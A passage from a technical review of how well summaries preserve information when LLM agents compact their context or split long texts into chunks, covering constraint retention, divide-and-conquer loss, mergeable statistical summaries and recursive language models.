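| Search, no history | 26.9 | 15.4 | 7.4 |
| Search, a summary | 52.9 | 42.6 | 34.6 |

The success rate in the first row falls because an agent interrupted later has fewer actions left to start over. At the 75% point, the edited files raise the success rate by 56 points and the summary adds another 14. At the 25% point, the summary adds nothing. A searching agent has no files to work from, so everything it has found must go into the summary, and its results get worse as there is more to summarize.

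This supports Salle and colleagues' explanation for the stable scores. But GPT-5.3-Codex also had files on PaperBench and still did badly with frequent compaction. Files show what the agent has done, but may not record which approaches it rejected or why.

Chen and colleagues also had a model list the information needed to continue each task and check every item against the summaries. The summaries preserved 69% of the items, omitted 25% and distorted 6%. Omissions and distortions seemed to cause different failures. The agent more often repeated earlier work when a summary had lost an important fact, and was more likely to stop early with a wrong result when a summary presented a guess as fact.

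### Why the estimates differ

The studies report very different amounts of loss:

| Test | Measure of success | Result |
| --- | --- | ---: |
| Salle and colleagues, Claude Code sessions | Next summary preserves the user's constraint | 81% |
| Salle and colleagues, ProgramBench | First summary states the rule | 69% |
| Chen and colleagues | Agent finishes the task after one compaction | 56.7% |
| Wang and colleagues, constraints in GitHub issues | Summary preserves the constraint | At most 28.6% |
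| Wang and colleagues, inserted constraints | Summary preserves the constraint | 17% |

The two results by Salle and colleagues differ partly because the Claude Code sessions include many feature requirements, which summaries rarely drop. In those sessions, the summaries preserved about 64% of process instructions and scope exclusions, close to the 69% for the ProgramBench rules.

The figures from Wang and colleagues are lower for several reasons. Most of their summarizers were open-weight models, such as gpt-oss-120b and much smaller ones. They also put most constraints in the first message of an unrelated conversation. Retention was lowest in the ordinary chat setting, where they built each 100,000-token context by joining about 128 separate conversations, so a summarizer could reasonably treat an instruction at the top as outdated. The proprietary model they tested, GPT-5.4-mini, preserved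 between 6.7% and 98% of the constraints depending on the setting and the summary instructions, so the model alone does not determine the result.

The constraints from GitHub issues are more natural because they were part of the task from the start, but no summarizer preserved more than 28.6% of them. Keeping only the last five turns, with no summary, preserved 17.5% because some agents had repeated the constraint while working.

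Chen and colleagues measured task completion, which depends on much more than whether a summary is complete. With summaries from Claude Opus 5, their best summarizer, the agent succeeded in 68.5% of cases, although it had solved every task three times before. The continuing agent could take only as many actions as the original run had left, and over 90% of failures came from using them all up. Even with its full history, an agent might sometimes need a few more actions than the original successful run. The software histories were also short, averaging 2,300 tokens for those interrupted at the 25% point. A tenth of that is about 230 tokens, far less room than a deployed agent's summary usually has.

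Longer inputs lose more detail because summaries grow much more slowly than the text they summarize. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models summarize inputs of different lengths. Summaries averaged about 980 tokens for inputs of about 2,000 tokens (48% of the original) and about 3,000 tokens for inputs of about 98,000 (3%). Asking for more detail helped only modestly. On one set of questions, gpt-oss-120b's summaries went from 0.8% of the input when it was told to be concise to 4.2% when it was told to be very detailed.

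The summaries also varied more from run to run as inputs got longer. Across ten attempts at the same 96,000-token input, the standard deviation of gpt-oss-120b's summary length was 69% of the mean, up from 20% at 4,000 tokens. The attempts also became less similar in content. Whether a particular fact survives therefore depends partly on chance, and testing only one summary per conversation cannot measure how much.

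Wang and colleagues found the same pattern for constraints. In conversations with many tool calls, the best open-weight summarizer preserved about 90% of constraints at 10,000 tokens and 36% at 100,000, with summaries of roughly equal length. Compacting earlier may preserve more each time, but it also means compacting more often. If an agent compacted every 10,000 tokens and each summary independently kept 90% of the constraints, 35% would remain after ten compactions, about the same as after one compaction at 100,000 tokens. The ProgramBench results suggest that constraints that survive one compaction are more likely to survive later ones than this calculation assumes, so early compaction would do better. None of these studies tracked constraints through the same session under both schedules.

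### Keeping more, or keeping instructions separate

Cim and colleagues propose a way around the fixed length of summaries. They divide the history into blocks, have the model summarize all the blocks in parallel, and join the results in order. This resembles the bottom level of a summarization tree with no merging above it. Each call also sees the full text before its block, whereas the context window of OpenAI's 2021 model was too short to make good use of that text.

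Smaller blocks led to more correct answers to questions about the history, but they also produced longer combined summaries, so the improvement does not show that dividing the text makes better use of space. With 4,000-token blocks, gpt-oss-120b kept 12% to 34% of the input, depending on the instructions and the material, compared with at most about 4% for a single summary. A longer summary also leaves less room in the context window, so the next compaction comes sooner.

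Instructions take up much less space than the rest of the history, so an agent can store them separately. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and copy any lasting constraint to a list, which the program attached to each summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the constraints, compared with 1% to 12% for the summaries alone. In a test with two possible answers, the share of answers that complied rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%.

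Exempting the original instructions from compaction is even simpler. Chen and colleagues kept the task prompt word for word in all of their tests. Inspect, a framework for testing AI agents, preserves system and input messages and summarizes the rest, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. With either arrangement, the ProgramBench rules would have stayed in context through all 30 compactions. Preserving the prompt doesn't protect instructions that a user adds halfway through a session, but a list like Wang and colleagues' can capture them.

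## Which tasks survive being split into summaries

Wang and colleagues' list of lasting instructions stays short and nearly complete because the model that writes it is told what to look for. A node in a summarization tree usually has no such guidance. The effect of this depends on the task, since some tasks lose nothing when a program splits the text into chunks and others become impossible.

### Dividing the loss into three parts

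Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, propose a way to identify where a divided task goes wrong. In their setup, each worker (a model call) reads one chunk and returns an output in a fixed format, and a manager (another call) combines the outputs into an answer. This is a tree of height 1, though the outputs don't have to be summaries.

Four scores describe the system:

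- *S*₀ is the score of the correct answer.
- *S*₁ is the score of the best possible manager, given the best worker outputs that the format allows.
- *S*₂ is the score of the actual manager, given those same ideal outputs.
- *S*₃ is the score of the actual manager, given what the workers really wrote.

The share of the ideal score that the system keeps is then

S₃/S₀ = (S₁/S₀) × (S₂/S₁) × (S₃/S₂).

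The three ratios measure what survives the split itself, the manager's mistakes and the workers' mistakes. Taking the negative logarithm of each ratio turns the product into a sum:

total loss = task loss + aggregator loss + model loss.

Suppose the four scores are 1, 0.90, 0.72 and 0.54. The ratios between successive scores are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.75, and the losses, which are the negative natural logs of those ratios, are 0.105, 0.223 and 0.288, for a total of 0.616. Perfect workers would raise the score from 0.54 to 0.72, and adding a perfect manager would raise it to 0.90. Raising it further would require a different split or output format.

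The equation is true by construction, since *S*₁ and *S*₂ cancel. It is useful for asking which part to fix, but *S*₁ and *S*₂ are hard to measure because nobody has the ideal worker outputs. Xu and colleagues therefore look at how scores change with chunk size to infer which loss dominates.

The definition is also incomplete for trees, because it limits the ideal outputs by format and length but doesn't specify whether the ideal worker may know the rest of the text. If the worker may know it, the ideal summary of chunk 4 of the detective novel mentions the glove, and leaving the glove out counts as a worker's mistake. If the worker may use only the chunk, the same omission is a task loss that no better worker could prevent. The second reading fits a summarization tree better, because the worker summarizing chunk 4 doesn't see the last chapter.

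### When chunking beats one long reading

A model that reads the whole text at once has no task or aggregator loss, but it may do worse as the text gets longer. Chunking works better when the loss from length is greater than the three losses of the divided system combined.

Xu and colleagues prove that chunking loses less than a single reading once the input is long enough, under two assumptions. First, the loss from a single reading, divided by length, must rise without limit. Second, the loss from chunking must grow no faster than length, which holds if each chunk adds at most a fixed amount. For example, suppose a single reading loses 0.01*T*² and chunking loses 0.1*T*, where *T* is the length in units of 10,000 tokens. The two losses are equal at 100,000 tokens, and chunking is better for anything longer.

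The proof doesn't establish that the better method performs well. In this example, both methods keep only 37% of the ideal score at the crossing point. At 200,000 tokens, chunking keeps 14% and the single reading keeps 2%.

The first assumption can be compared with models' accuracy on inputs of different lengths, each read whole. One task was to retrieve the value stored under a given key, and the other was to find a number by its rank in a list, such as the fifth-smallest. If the loss grew exactly in proportion to length, it would double in the last column.

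| Task and model | 1,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | Growth in loss over the last doubling |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Value, GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | No loss |
| Value, GPT-4o mini | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 3.4 times |
| Value, Llama 3.1 70B | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 20 times |
| Number, GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 1.8 times |
| Number, GPT-4o mini | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 2.2 times |
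| Number, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 2.6 times |

The results partly support this. GPT-4o lost nothing on retrieval, and its loss on finding numbers grew less than threefold while the input grew 128-fold. But all three models often missed the number even in a short list. Excluding that starting loss, the loss grew 2.9 to 4.1 times over the last doubling of input length, faster than the length itself.

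Two things limit how far this pattern extends. These models accept at most 128,000 tokens, and the steepest drop comes right at that maximum. On many tests, the loss also cannot keep growing, because a model that guesses among four options still gets a quarter of the questions right, so its loss levels off at about 1.4 however long the text is. The proof may therefore describe a range of lengths well but fail as texts grow without bound, which is the case it addresses.

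The second assumption, by contrast, is too pessimistic for these tasks. GPT-4o mini found the right number in 71% of lists of 1,000 tokens. If it had to process all 128 chunks of a long list correctly, it would almost never succeed. Its actual accuracy with 1,000-token chunks was 49%, because a mistake in a chunk can affect the answer only if that chunk contains one of the relevant numbers.

### Six tasks at 128,000 tokens

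The main experiments cover six tasks with inputs of 128,000 tokens, which the program cut into chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. The table compares the score from reading the whole input at once with the range of scores across the seven chunk sizes. Scores are accuracy, except that open questions use F1 (a measure of word overlap that combines precision and recall) and summaries use ROUGE.

| Task | GPT-4o mini, whole | GPT-4o mini, chunked | Llama 70B, whole | Llama 70B, chunked |
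| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Retrieve a value | 0.60 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.15 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Find a number | 0.11 | 0.45–0.55 | 0.09 | 0.39–0.57 |
| Open questions | 0.23 | 0.22–0.42 | 0.56 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.31 | 0.33–0.48 | 0.23 | 0.15–0.46 |
| Summarize a book | 0.13 | 0.08–0.15 | 0.19 | 0.16–0.28 |
| Name a masked character | 0.19 | 0.12–0.18 | 0.18 | 0.04–0.17 |

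Chunking helped greatly with retrieval and with finding numbers. When finding numbers, both models also beat GPT-4o, a stronger model that scored only 0.33 when it read the whole list at once.

The gains on summaries were smaller and depended on chunk size. Llama did best with chunks of 8,000 tokens, but with 1,000-token chunks both models scored lower than when they read the whole text at once. GPT-4o mini gained only 0.02 even at its best chunk sizes. Choosing the best of seven sizes after seeing the scores also biases the comparison towards chunking.

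A developer wouldn't have to test every chunk size on every document, though. Xu and colleagues found that trying each size on five randomly chosen documents usually led to a good choice. For Llama's summaries, the size that did best on five documents was 16,000 tokens, which scored 0.24 on the full set. Testing on ten documents identified the best size overall, which scored 0.28.

Identifying a masked character is the exception. Models read a script in which one character's name was hidden and had to work out who it was. Chunking never beat reading the whole script, and Llama's accuracy rose from 0.04 with the smallest chunks to 0.17 with the largest, as one would expect if the clues were spread across scenes. But the models mostly failed even with the whole script, where accuracy reached only 0.18, so splitting explains little of the failure with large chunks.

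Letting neighbouring chunks share 1,000 tokens made little difference. In the test, which used only Llama, the summary score rose from 0.24 to 0.25 with 16,000-token chunks and fell from 0.23 to 0.19 with 4,000-token chunks. Scores on open questions fell at both sizes, and scores on the masked character task stayed the same. Overlap could keep the dance in *Pride and Prejudice* together with its explanation, which was probably close to the cut, but it cannot connect a glove in chunk 4 with a solution in chunk 100.

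*ChunkRank* (2026) repeats part of the comparison with a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5. On a set of questions that each need a single passage, chunking and whole reading scored about the same (36% and 35%). On questions that combine facts from several passages, chunking scored 34.6% and whole reading 55.1%. The documents in that test averaged only about 1,300 tokens, and *ChunkRank* deliberately cut them into 256-token pieces. A model of this class loses almost nothing when it reads a text that short, so chunking could not help and still split up the evidence. Some of the loss also came from the merging step, which took the first non-blank answer instead of combining answers.

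### What each chunk has to return

Some of the loss from splitting comes from asking the chunks for the wrong thing. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a list that a program has split in two:

- The first chunk contains 3, 5 and 90.
- The second chunk contains 4, 52 and 61.

If both workers receive the original question, they correctly return 5 and 52 for their own parts of the input. The right answer for the whole input is 4, which no manager can recover from those two outputs.

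If each worker returns its two smallest numbers instead, the manager receives 3, 5, 4 and 52 and can pick out 4. This always works because only one number in the list is smaller than the answer, so the answer must be among the two smallest numbers in its chunk. The same rule works at every level of a tree, because each merge can pass on the two smallest numbers it receives. Finding the *k*th-smallest number takes *k* numbers from each chunk.

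In Xu and colleagues' system, a planner model reads the original question and writes separate instructions for the workers and the manager. Its prompts did visibly better than simple ones that gave each worker the original task. The researchers count this improvement as lower aggregator loss, but by their own definitions much of it is lower task loss, because the planner changed what the workers return.

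Planning can also go wrong. In one example, every call included a multiple-choice question about how users are most likely to dress for a master's graduation. But the planner's instructions had each worker concentrate on one of the four options without specifying which, so a worker could discard evidence for the other three. The manager's instructions were to give an overview of trends rather than choose an option, so the answer could also be lost at that step.

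For some questions no short output is enough. The median is the middle number of a sorted list. Here are two sets of three chunks:

| | Chunk 1 | Chunk 2 | Chunk 3 | Medians of the chunks | Overall median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | ---: |
| First set | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 | 2, 5, 8 | 5 |
| Second set | 1, 2, 20 | 4, 5, 21 | 7, 8, 22 | 2, 5, 8 | 7 |

A manager that receives only the three medians has the same input in both cases and must get at least one of them wrong.

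Returning a few more numbers per chunk isn't enough, in general, to find the overall median. Depending on how many very small and very large numbers the other chunks contain, any number in a given chunk could be the median. A worker that can't see the other chunks therefore has to return every number in its own, so its output grows with the size of the chunk.

Rereading the source relaxes this limit. A program that reads a list once needs memory roughly proportional to the list's length to find the exact median. If it can read the list twice, it needs memory roughly proportional to only the square root of the length, because the first pass narrows down where the median lies and the second searches only that range.

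### Lossy summaries that merge safely

An approximate median is much easier, and it belongs to a family of summaries whose errors don't build up. *Mergeable Summaries* (Agarwal, Cormode and colleagues, 2012) studies compact summaries of large datasets, such as estimates of how often each item occurs. It defines a type of summary as mergeable if any two can be combined into one that covers both datasets with the same guaranteed error and size limit. The result can be merged again, any number of times and in any order.

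Their simplest example, the MG summary, counts frequent items with a fixed number of counters. Suppose a program tracks how often characters' names appear in the two halves of the harbour novel but can keep only two names. For each half, it counts all the names, subtracts the third-largest count from every count, and drops any name left with zero or less. To merge the halves, it adds each name's remaining counts together and repeats the subtraction.

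| | Ines | Tomas | Rosa | Paulo |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| First half, true count | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| First half, summary | 3 | 1 | – | – |
| Second half, true count | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Second half, summary | 2 | – | 2 | – |
| Merged summary | 4 | – | 1 | – |
| Whole book, true count | 9 | 3 | 6 | 2 |

The merged counts are too low by up to 5. No count is ever too high, and none is ever too low by more than *n*/(*k* + 1), where *n* is the total number of mentions and *k* is the number of counters. Here that limit is 20/3, or about 6.7.

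Each subtraction of 1 removes one mention each of at least three different names. The book has only 20 mentions, so there can be at most six subtractions, whether they happen at the leaves or in merges. Extra merges don't add mentions to remove, so a tall tree has the same bound as a single pass.

The bound limits the worst case, but merging can still make a particular result less accurate. If the program had counted all four names over the whole book and cut the list down once, it would have subtracted 3 from each count instead of 5. The summary can also lose a rare item completely, such as a glove that the book mentions once. The guarantee allows this because the count is off by only one.

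Agarwal and colleagues approximate medians by keeping a sample of the numbers. In the basic version, each merge combines two samples of equal size, sorts them, and keeps every second number, starting at random from the first or second. The random start makes overestimates as likely as underestimates, so errors from different merges tend to cancel. In a refined version, the summary size needed for a given accuracy and probability of success doesn't depend on how many numbers there are.

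Some compact summaries can't be combined accurately. *Moment-Based Quantile Sketches for Efficient High Cardinality Aggregation Queries* (2018) gives the example of a histogram whose bars each cover the same number of items. The histogram doesn't record how items are spread within each bar, so when bars from two histograms overlap, a program needs more data to combine them accurately.

Other summaries are only one-way mergeable. A program can keep adding fresh summaries to one main summary, as in incremental updating, but it has no guarantee if it combines two summaries that are themselves merged, as in hierarchical merging. Agarwal and colleagues show that the GK summary, a popular method for estimating medians, is one-way mergeable, but they could neither prove nor disprove that it is fully mergeable. For such summaries, merging in a tree is more demanding than updating, whereas models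 that summarize novels have usually produced more coherent text by merging.

Nobody has proved a comparable bound for prose summaries. They are closer to t-digest, a statistical method that *Relative Error Streaming Quantiles with Seamless Mergeability via Adaptive Compactors* (2025) describes as fully mergeable and usually very accurate in practice, but without a worst-case guarantee. On some data, its error can be almost arbitrarily large.

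### Knowing the question in advance

In all the successful examples, the question was settled before anyone decided what to keep. Keeping the two smallest numbers from each chunk is enough to find the second smallest overall. The MG summary works because its designers wanted to find frequent items and accepted losing rare ones. The writer of a general summary of chunk 4 has to guess what later steps will need. If the subtask includes the question, the writer can safely discard almost everything that doesn't help answer it.

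Wu and colleagues originally described decomposition as question-driven. In their general procedure, a model that cannot do a task directly generates one smaller task, receives the answer, and then either generates another or stops, so each subtask can depend on earlier answers. For a report on climate policy, the first subtask might be to list the most promising interventions, and a later one to find out how effective reducing food waste is.

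For books, they used a fixed rule instead. This made the system simpler to build and train, but it could no longer query a leaf about the glove. Their small trial partly restored this ability by putting a question in every node's instructions, which nearly tripled the correct answers at the root.

One objection is that the question is often unknown when the summaries are written. Someone who wants a summary of an unfamiliar novel can't list the details that will matter, and neither can an agent's user who will change the plan tomorrow. Some questions arise only from reading the text. Nobody would ask about a glove in a mystery, for example, before reading the solution. A planner that writes all its instructions in advance can't help in these cases.

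The other objection is that even when a question is known in advance, answering it may require nearly all of the source. Tirmazi and colleagues, for example, tested a model on recognizing web addresses from a list. Although the task was known in advance, the model could only guess from its summary which addresses had been on the list.

Some tasks that depend on the whole input need every detail of it, such as finding an exact median, while others need only a little information from each part. Counting the complaints in an archive of letters takes one yes or no per letter. Each worker can return the number of complaints in its chunk, and adding up those numbers loses nothing. The task survives splitting if the workers classify the letters reliably, but a prose summary that says "many customers complained" would lose the count.

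### Keeping the source within reach

When the question only becomes clear later, the remaining option is to keep the source available. Wu and colleagues proposed this for both the people who judge summaries and the model itself. A judge at an upper node would treat the child summaries as an aid to summarizing the original pages, rather than as the text to summarize, and could open those pages when the summaries were confusing or contradictory. Wu and colleagues thought this would be especially useful if the model could also answer questions about the text.

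It would also have made the training reward a good description of the book at the root, rather than a good description of other summaries. The judge would have to look up passages but still wouldn't have to read the whole book.

The proposal would be better at catching contradictions than plausible false statements, because someone has to notice a reason to check the book. In the summary of *In an Instant*, Mo dies and then attends a wedding, which would send any careful judge back to the book. The false statement "He asks for her hand in marriage" is plausible and would probably pass without a check.

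Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, go further and avoid giving the model the full text. Their system stores the input as a variable in a running Python program. It gives the model the input's length and instructions for accessing it, and may also show the first few lines. The model then writes code to search the text, split it up and call other models on the pieces with whatever questions it chooses. The code stores the results in more variables, and the model sees only a shortened printout before deciding on its next step.

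A summarization tree also calls models on pieces of a text, but each level replaces the one below. Here the original stays intact, so the model can query it again based on the result of its last query.

The researchers tested this on four tasks:

- **CodeQA:** multiple-choice questions about a collection of source code.
- **BrowseComp-Plus:** questions whose answers require combining facts from a few of 1,000 documents.
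- **OOLONG:** questions that require classifying nearly every entry in a long list and combining the results.
- **OOLONG-Pairs:** similar questions about nearly every pair of entries.

All methods in the table use GPT-5 for the final answer, though some use smaller models for other steps. "Recursive" is the new system, and the compaction agent summarizes documents as its context fills up.

| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
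| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Input length in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| Direct reading | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction agent | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, no calls to other models | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive, one level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
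| Recursive, up to three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

Compaction did fairly well on BrowseComp-Plus, where the answer depends on a few documents and the agent knows the question while it summarizes. It still scored about 21 points below the recursive system with one level of calls.

Some of that gap probably comes from the difference in models. GPT-5-nano wrote the compactions, to save money, while the recursive system made its calls to the larger GPT-5-mini. When both methods used only Qwen3-Coder, the gap on BrowseComp-Plus was much smaller, with compaction scoring 38.0 and the recursive system 44.7, but a second level of calls raised the recursive score to 68.0.

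The compaction agent's score of 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs is weak evidence of what compaction loses, because GPT-5 got the same score when it read the list directly. The agent may never have compacted anything, since the 32,000-token input takes up less than an eighth of the 272,000 tokens that GPT-5 accepts. Its average cost was also about the same as for direct reading ($0.13 against $0.16). The score shows that GPT-5 could not compare so many pairs without writing code.

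In the other rows, keeping the input in a file was enough for BrowseComp-Plus, where the coding agent had the best score, but it barely helped on OOLONG-Pairs. That task required a program that goes through the entries and combines the results exactly. Calls to other models improved the score further because those models could classify entries by meaning instead of by keyword. Like the count of complaints, the task needs a little information about every entry, and a program can store this for thousands of entries without summarizing it.

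How the model divides the task still matters. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-Mini, a set of hard reasoning problems whose steps depend on each other. The hints in the last column were instructions to the model on how to break problems down.

| Subject | Direct | Recursive | Recursive, with hints |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
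| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |

When the recursive system chose its own approach, it was far better than the plain model at chess and logic but far worse at mathematics and computer science. With hints, it was better in every subject. A recursive system could evidently solve the mathematics and computer science problems, but the model often didn't find a good way to do it on its own. Adding levels of calls can also multiply mistakes. Qwen3-Coder often wrote code with syntax errors, and its score on OOLONG fell from 48.0 with one level of calls to 26.0 with two.

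None of these tasks requires a general summary, so they don't show whether a recursive system would have kept the glove in its summary. After reading the solution, the model could search the earlier chapters for gloves, which no node in a summarization tree can do. But it would have to decide to search without being prompted, since the instruction "summarize this novel" doesn't suggest it.

Coding agents may face the same difficulty, since access to a saved history did not improve their scores. Salle and colleagues point out that tests of recursive systems supply the long input at the start, whereas an agent produces its own history while it works. The model in a recursive system starts with almost none of the text and has to search for what it needs, but an agent with a fluent summary can start from that.
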